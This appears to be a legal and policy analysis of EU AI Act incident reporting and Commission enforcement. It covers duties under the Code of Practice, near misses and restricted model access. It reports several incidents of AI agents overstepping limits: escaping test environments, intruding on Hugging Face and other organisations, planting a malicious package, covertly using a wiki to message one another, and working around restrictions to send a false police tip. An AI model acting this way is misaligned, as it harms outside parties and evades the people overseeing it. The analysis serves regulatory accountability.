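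Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article for the legal website Lawfare.

If the research prototype had acted alone, without GPT-5.6 Sol, the harm to Hugging Face would have been almost the same. Yet on the narrow reading of the Act, OpenAI would have had no duty to report it, because no model on the market would have been involved. Companies often test their most capable models long before release, with the fewest safeguards, so this gap in reporting covers some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

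Meta, which has not signed the code, has the same duties under Article 55 as OpenAI but has made no promise about cybersecurity breaches. It would have to report an intrusion like this one only if the intrusion caused one of the Act's four harms, which is doubtful on these facts. The argument that the incident was reportable is therefore stronger for a signatory than for the industry as a whole.

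For two months, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, writing roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment. It filed an incident report, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, it is unclear which reporting deadline applied, if any did, because nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm.

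Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether the company reported "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires. Regnier stressed that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

Outside researchers discovered the wiki, which points to another weakness. The deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that doesn't notice one can't miss them. The code tries to prevent this through Measure 9.1, which requires signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, and to make it easy for users and other outsiders to report problems. A company that ignored those sources would breach its commitments even if its five-day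 deadline had never started.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents, and OpenAI reported the wiki despite doubts about whether it had to. This is the main evidence against a pessimistic view. Companies may well prefer reporting a doubtful case to explaining later why they did not, but a company under more commercial pressure could choose differently. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not reach the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

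GovAI also criticises the EU rules for not requiring an independent investigation. The AI Office receives the company's own account of what its model did and why. The code would have allowed OpenAI to write its root cause analysis alone, but in this case the company arranged for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study its models' behaviour. They published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report.

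### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic began disclosing similar incidents on 30 July. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the original case as one in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By 9 September the company had disclosed four incidents, which it reviewed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four happened during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package into a public software repository.

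Under the code, break-ins at real organisations look like serious cybersecurity breaches, which have a five-day reporting deadline. The models had been told their targets were simulated, but this makes no difference because Measure 9.3 depends on what a model's involvement led to, not on what the model or its testers believed. The malicious package is harder to classify because the attack may not have been serious if nobody installed it. If it reached hundreds of companies, it would be close to the large-scale attacks that the cyber offence category is about.

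As with OpenAI, it matters which models were on the EU market. A company might find old incidents only when it goes back through its test records. The five-day deadline would then run from when it recognised what its model had done, possibly months after the event. Signatories may combine similar incidents in one report if they happen within the reporting period of the first, so Anthropic might not have needed a separate report for each one.

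On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a different group of events in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. *Fortune* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

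The false tip would probably not be a serious incident under either the Act or the code. It caused no serious harm to a person, was not a cybersecurity breach in any ordinary sense, and had no effect in the EU. Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, so someone would first have to establish that it poses systemic risk. If Anthropic learned of the tip only shortly before reporting it, the delay would not have broken a deadline either. Still, if the police had acted on the tip, an innocent person could have been seriously harmed.

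*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports a similar incident at Google. The company said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test. Google has signed the code, so the same five-day deadline would apply if the breaches were serious and the model was covered.

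### Near misses

The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Suppose an agent in a test finds a working password for a hospital's network and the testers stop it before it logs in. The hospital is unharmed and the company has no breach to report within five days, but it has learned something important about its model.

A near miss is one of the events that can oblige a signatory to update its Model Report under Measure 7.6. In practice, the company has to recheck its justification for accepting the model's risks. If the report relied on the test environment being secure, an agent's escape undermines that justification, whether or not the agent then attacks anybody.

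The agents' unauthorised internet access in late May looks like a near miss for Hugging Face. They had not yet attacked the company, but they had already got past a barrier that should have made an attack impossible. If OpenAI had treated this as a reason to reassess its models, it might have stopped the evaluation weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI has written that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

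Measure 7.6 is also broader than the reporting deadlines, because it covers near misses and serious incidents involving "the model or a similar model". A similar model is one that the signatory assumes to have materially similar capabilities, tendencies and access to tools. It need not pose systemic risk in the legal sense, and it can belong to another company. So even if OpenAI's prototype was exempt, its behaviour was a reason to review the report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic and Google also had reason to review their own reports after 21 July, if they thought their models were similar to the prototype.

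The duty is much slower than the duty to report a serious incident, because the code sets no fixed deadline for finishing the update. The code also requires no separate report for a near miss, so the AI Office may never hear about the event if the company decides that its justification still holds. The office would normally find out only if a serious incident followed, because the final report on that incident must include relevant data on near misses. The final report on July's intrusion would arguably have to include the warnings from May and June.

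### How the Commission responded

The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, after the intrusion but while OpenAI was still investigating it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to a range of providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Next Web, citing Euronews, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

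On 9 October the AI Office's scientific panel of independent experts held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models. The European Commission lists the meeting's other two topics as self-improving AI systems and how well people can monitor models. In opening remarks, Executive Vice-President Virkkunen said that the requests covered three topics, the first being security, including whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she named security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

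The same day, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. It raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Lawyers quoted in the coverage thought the research exemption placed testing outside the Act's scope.

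The Commission's questions suggest a way to avoid part of that dispute, though they do not settle it. The Article 55 duties on a company's released models allow the AI Office to ask how the company contains its models and what it has changed since July, even if the escaped model was a prototype.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises a report by the news site Rapporteur. The request for a total suggests that, four months after the intrusion, the Commission was not confident it had heard about every incident.

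## The Commission's first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information about general-purpose models, test them, order changes and impose fines. It used these powers in the autumn to question OpenAI and Anthropic. Its publicly known enforcement steps up to early December were all requests for information, so companies do not yet know how strictly it will judge their assessments of cyber offence.

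### Requests, tests, orders and fines

Four articles of the AI Act set out these powers, as Cornelißen explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The last column applies them to Heron 2, the invented model from the worked example.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Possible use for Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Ask for records of the ten practice intrusions |
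| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | Run its own hacking tests or have others run them |
| 93 | Order a provider to meet its duties, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Require stronger filters |
| 101 | Impose fines | Penalise the company if it never assessed cyber-attacks |

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

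The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to a model or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request. This matters for cyber offence because the AI Office depends heavily on companies' own test results. If Heron 2's developer reported the one intrusion the model completed with a plain prompt but left out the three it completed with better tools, the Commission could fine the developer for that answer alone.

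Before ordering measures under Article 93, the Commission normally holds a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The provider can offer commitments, such as limiting its model's strongest hacking capabilities to vetted users, and the Commission can make them binding. This is probably quicker than a court case, but attackers may be able to use the model during the dialogue.

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026), also describes three new ways for the AI Office to learn about problems: a public complaint tool, a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool may be the most useful for monitoring cyber offence risk, because an employee might know that a company stopped testing early or ignored an alarming result, which would be hard to discover from its Model Report.

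### What signing changes in a dispute over cyber offence

The AI Office may suspect that a company has underestimated how much its model helps attackers. If the company has signed the code, the Office should already have the company's cyber risk tiers, test results and reasons for releasing the model. The Office can check whether the testers drew out the model's full ability and whether outsiders also tested it. The company cannot argue that cyber offence is not a systemic risk.

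A non-signatory such as Meta would first have to explain its own method. It might use different tiers or none, and it could argue that some attacks fall outside the Act because weaker models already make them possible. The dispute would first be about what the company should have assessed, and then about whether it had assessed it properly.

The maximum fine is the same for both companies. The Commission cannot fine a signatory simply for departing from the code, because a fine requires a breach of the Act or of a request or order under it. But Article 101, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to take account of commitments in a code when it sets a fine. That could help a signatory that made an honest mistake, but would be a weak defence for one that ignored its own cyber tiers.

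### The action plan of July 2026

On 7 July, less than four weeks before its enforcement powers began, the Commission presented its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The plan describes the strongest cyber capabilities as concentrated in a small number of models for now. The Commission expects criminals to gain access to these capabilities as open-source models improve. It also warns that AI's ability to find software flaws is improving faster than its ability to fix them, which favours attackers.

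The plan creates no new duties for the providers of these models. The Commission relies instead on the AI Act, which it says covers the misuse of models for cyber-attacks, and on the code, which gives the details. Roccia's *A view from Brussels* lists the safety of models with high cyber capability as the first of the plan's three priorities, and enforcement of the Act as one means of achieving it.

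Three of the Commission's promises concern access and testing:

| Promise | Who is responsible | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A blueprint for giving European organisations access to models with advanced cyber capabilities | Commission, with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Last quarter of 2026 |
| A secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity work | ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre | Last quarter of 2026 |
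| An EU capacity for evaluating models, including their cyber risks | Commission | 2027 |

The blueprint responds to a complaint that companies, most of them outside Europe, decide who can use their strongest models without explaining their criteria. It will suggest criteria for choosing which organisations get access, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and security conditions they should meet. It will also cover what to do if a company or a foreign government cuts off access. This became a practical concern in June, when US restrictions affected Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

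The Commission links the blueprint to the code by noting that the code lists staged access as an example of a safety mitigation. The blueprint will be voluntary, but the AI Office could easily come to use it as a benchmark for programmes like Heron 2's, with its forty vetted security firms. The blueprint's two aims also partly conflict, because giving more hospitals and power companies access should help them find flaws before attackers do, but every new user is another account that criminals could steal.

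The testing platform is for defenders who want to know whether a model can help them find flaws or respond to attacks. Participants will pay their own costs and use their own access to the models, so the platform will not help organisations without it. The Commission says the platform is not meant for checking compliance with the AI Act.

The planned evaluation capacity will check risks by testing models and the safeguards around them. The Commission wants it partly because most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the capacity should be operational in 2027. That is late, given how quickly OpenAI's models went from High to Critical.

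The new capacity will have to help providers comply with the code and support the AI Office's supervision of them. Combining these roles could save work, because a provider must include any available outside evaluations with its Model Report. But the evaluators may find it awkward to give the regulator evidence against a company they have been advising. The Commission says only that the capacity will not certify compliance.

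### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU.

It is not clear exactly who received the requests. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Executive Vice-President Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models were among the recipients but did not name any. The Commission did not send requests to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some. Cornelißen writes that more than 30 providers received requests, but Euractiv gives that figure only for questions about copyright. The number of companies that had to answer safety questions is therefore unknown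 and may be much smaller.

Virkkunen described the safety questions as covering:

- how companies protect their models and infrastructure, including from theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

None of these questions is directly about cyber offence. The last two come closest, because outside evaluators test models' hacking skills and monitoring can reveal attackers among a company's users. The additional questions on Article 55 may have addressed it more directly, but the public accounts do not mention any request for a company's cyber tiers or test results.

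Companies must answer the Commission's requests. Euractiv reports that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send another request and then fine the company if it still does not answer.

Monitoring had already come up five weeks earlier, when the signatories met the AI Office on 17 July. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office presented ways of analysing how people use models after release and explained that the results could support both post-market monitoring and assessing systemic risk.

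Such data could improve estimates like Heron 2's figure of 200 ransomware groups, but monitoring has limits. A company cannot see how people use a model after downloading it, and a security firm testing a client's network can look much like a criminal attacking it.

### Models offered only to selected partners

Companies increasingly restrict access to models because of their cyber capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos only to vetted institutions, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The ICT Business article *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Anthropic added 150 companies in 15 countries to the programme in June.

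Mythos is almost certainly the kind of model the Act's extra duties are meant for. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS saw "little doubt" that it would count as posing systemic risk. But a provider's duties begin when it places a model on the EU market, and it is unclear whether a restricted release does that.

Whether supplying a model to partners counts as placing it on the EU market depends on where the partners are and what they do with the model. The Act defines placing on the market as first supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity (European Commission, 2025). The definition covers both free and paid supply and sets no minimum number of customers. One example in the Commission's guidelines is copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure, which could involve a single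 customer.

| Who uses the model (invented cases) | Is it on the EU market? |
|---|---|
| A bank in Frankfurt, to scan its own software | Very probably, even if the bank pays nothing |
| Partners outside the EU, only on their own systems there | Probably not |
| A partner outside the EU that builds the model into a product it sells in the EU | Yes |
| Only the developer's own staff, for work that is essential to a service it provides to others | Yes, according to the guidelines |

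In the third case, the developer is normally the provider. If the developer has clearly ruled out any use of the model in the EU, the partner that sells the product becomes the provider. A company that wants to keep a powerful hacking model out of the EU rules therefore has to rule out its use in the EU explicitly.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amended Act, shows that Article 2(8) still exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer might argue that this exemption covers a limited preview because the preview is only a test. That argument would be weak if partners were using the model to find and fix flaws in software they depend on, because they would be getting the benefit of a finished product.

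The last case in the table is more controversial. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) identifies four readings of Article 2 that would bring models used only inside a company under the Act, and examines objections, including the complicated exception for scientific research. The guidelines support the broader view for some internal uses but call for a case-by-case assessment.

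Restricting access to a model does not take it out of the systemic-risk category. The guidelines reject the argument that a model poses no systemic risk because its provider has safeguards in place. By the same logic, Anthropic could cite its limited release of Mythos as evidence that it had reduced the risk, but not as a reason to skip the assessment.

In its April statement on Anthropic's cyber models, which RTÉ also reported, the Commission treated signatories' duty under the code to assess risks as covering services not offered in Europe. This makes sense for safety, since someone who stole access to Mythos from a partner in the United States could use it to attack a hospital in Spain. But if the model were not on the EU market, the Commission would struggle to find a breach of the Act that it could punish with a fine.

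### How long the EU waited for Mythos

ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after its release to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). It got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* traces the longer wait:

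- In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos could outperform people at finding and exploiting flaws.
- In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access. A parliamentary committee also invited Anthropic to a hearing, which the company declined because of the short notice.
- In June, Anthropic agreed in principle to give ENISA access.
- On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5.

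The Next Web argues that a voluntary arrangement after months of political pressure sets a very different precedent from a regulator using its legal powers. That is true, but the Commission could not have ordered access before 2 August, so it had that power for less than six weeks of the wait. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* noted in May that the AI Office had not used its power to designate models as posing systemic risk. Designation would probably have made little difference, since the Act already presumes systemic risk in any model above the compute threshold.

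Techzine reports that ENISA's access does not include the later version, Mythos 5.1, and neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which safeguards were active in the version it is testing. If all the refusals are in place, ENISA would learn what an ordinary user could do, but not what an attacker could do after bypassing them. ENISA is also a cybersecurity agency and does not supervise general-purpose models, so its results could inform the AI Office but not replace an evaluation under Article 92.

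### Is the AI Office too small and too slow?

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The code's chairs had urged the Commission to have 100 people working on AI safety. Cyber offence is only one of the unit's subjects, and covering it requires people who can judge whether a company's tests of its models' hacking ability were hard enough. Such people are scarce and can earn far more at the companies they would be supervising.

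The workload is also likely to grow. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the 10^25 threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold would let a small team concentrate on the models most likely to be useful to attackers.

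Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post, according to 高. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. An official said that OpenAI had told the Commission first, but even if it did, the AI Office had depended on the company for the information.

The Commission denies that its rules are weak. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act was "fully enforced" and that it was high time for providers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases. It can also point to its earlier contacts with companies, including regular technical meetings with Anthropic since August 2025, and to a new lead scientific adviser who supports its work on model testing.

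This answers the complaint about inaction better than the complaint about staffing. The Commission sent requests three weeks after gaining its powers, which was reasonably quick, and it makes sense to collect evidence before ordering a recall. But "fully enforced" is an exaggeration while providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The threat of a recall is also less convincing if the AI Office lacks the people to show that a model is too dangerous to stay on the market.

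### Guidance, and the next version of the code

The Commission does not appear to have published guidance on cyber offence or on any of the other three specified risks. Its guidelines on general-purpose models explain who has to comply and when, but not how large an attack has to be to count as "large-scale".

The European Commission has published research on other parts of the code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, dated 28 October 2026, concerns Commitment 8, under which signatories decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk. The study covers four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. It also includes a checklist for companies.

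The study is not specific to cyber offence, but the warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face intrusion show why these roles matter. If the staff on call can let a test continue after an alert, someone clearly responsible for cyber risk needs to hear about it and have the authority to stop the test.

Guidance would also help on agents that attack without instructions. The European Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. It notes that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it considers whether to designate the model as posing systemic risk, and it refers providers to several existing parts of the Safety and Security chapter. It has not settled whether an unprompted attack belongs under cyber offence, loss of control or both.

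There is no announced plan to change the list of four risks or the definition of cyber offence. The action plan proposes measures alongside the code, such as the access blueprint and criteria for outside evaluators. The Commission has committed to reviewing the code at least every two years, so the first review should take place by the summer of 2027.

If the review led to a new definition, the Commission would have to judge whether the revised code was adequate and then invite the signatories to sign it. A company could refuse. But if the new text expressly covered attacks that AI agents start by themselves, for example, that company would still have to assess any such attacks that met the Act's definition of systemic risk.
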